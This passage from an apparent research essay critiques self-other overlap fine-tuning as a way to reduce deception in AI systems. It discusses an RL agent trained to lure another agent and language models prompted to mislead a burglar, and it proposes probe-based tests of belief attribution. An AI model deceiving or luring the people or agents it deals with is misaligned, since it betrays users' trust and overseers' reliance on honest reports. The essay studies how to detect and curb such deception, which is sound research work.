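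Carauleanu and colleagues respond to the general form of this concern by saying that they want to increase overlap only where it doesn't harm performance. In the experiment with the blue and red agents, the velocity term serves this purpose. They compare it to the penalty that keeps a chatbot from drifting too far from the original model during training on human feedback. They used no such term for the language models, relying instead on changing a single layer and on task-specific prompts. They expect to add a term for preserving abilities in larger experiments. They also cite the results on Perspectives.

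This is a reasonable answer for a narrow intervention. If the training affects only cases like recommendations to burglars, it won't change how the model handles sandwiches, but it will also tell us very little about how the model attributes beliefs. If it affects a process the model uses for people in general, it is more interesting as evidence for simulation, but it should then damage the distinctions Byrnes is worried about. False-belief tasks would be a good way to test for this damage.

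Further training could also undo the overlap. For example, a system that learns to predict its rewards might, because of overlap, expect one when the user is about to eat a sandwich. Each time the user eats and no reward arrives, the system lowers its expectation, until it no longer expects a reward. Something similar could happen with beliefs, because a model that confused Noor's information with its own would predict text less accurately and would learn to separate the two again. The experiment with the blue agent doesn't test this, since the researchers applied the overlap loss throughout the training that rewarded deception. A test would need to remove that loss and check whether the blue agent went back to luring the red one.

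Overlap between representations of self and other also needn't produce the attitudes people hope to get from it. *Against empathy-by-default* points out that our brains can attach entirely different feelings to situations that have a lot in common, and gives the example of having different opinions about tofu and feta. A model could likewise represent "I get the espresso machine" and "Bob gets the espresso machine" in very similar ways and still pursue only one of them, if a later layer is sensitive to the small difference that remains.

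### Finding the self to begin with

Kuhn and colleagues, who take some inspiration from the method, call it "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it depends on accurately identifying the model's representations of itself and others. Carauleanu and colleagues identify these by the wording of the prompts. They assume that the change in activations when "you" and "yourself" replace "Bob" reflects the difference between self and other, but it also reflects the differences between a pronoun and a name and between the second and third person.

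The "you" in such a prompt may not refer to the model either. In the burglar scenario, "you" are in a house and want to steal an espresso machine. If a chat model answers by playing characters, this "you" is another character, and training has made it more like Bob. The assistant that the user normally talks to may have barely been involved in that training. The researchers propose replacing "you" and "Bob" with the labels that mark the assistant's and the user's turns in a conversation, which would at least involve the character whose honesty matters most.

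Some researchers have looked for a representation of the self more directly. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports a direction that distinguishes self-referential processing in the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama, at 6.25 percent of the model's depth. In a control, the activations showed no corresponding pattern when the same vocabulary appeared in contexts that weren't about the model. If this finding is correct, one could check whether SOO fine-tuning changes the direction. If it doesn't, that would suggest that "you" in the burglar prompts was never the self that the method is supposed to be about. But describing its own processing is quite different for a model from suggesting a room to itself, so even a real representation of the first might play no part in the second.

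The probes used by Zhu and colleagues are a better starting point for studying beliefs. Carauleanu and colleagues cite the finding from these probes that Mistral-7B represents both the observer's belief and the protagonist's, but they don't use the probes themselves. One could train both probes on Mistral before and after SOO fine-tuning and compare their accuracy on stories like Noor's. If the training had merged Noor's information with the model's own, the observer's belief should be as easy to decode as before, but the protagonist's should be harder, and the model should give more egocentric answers. If both probes worked as well as before and the answers about Noor stayed the same, Mistral would have become more honest with Bob without any detectable change in how it attributes beliefs.
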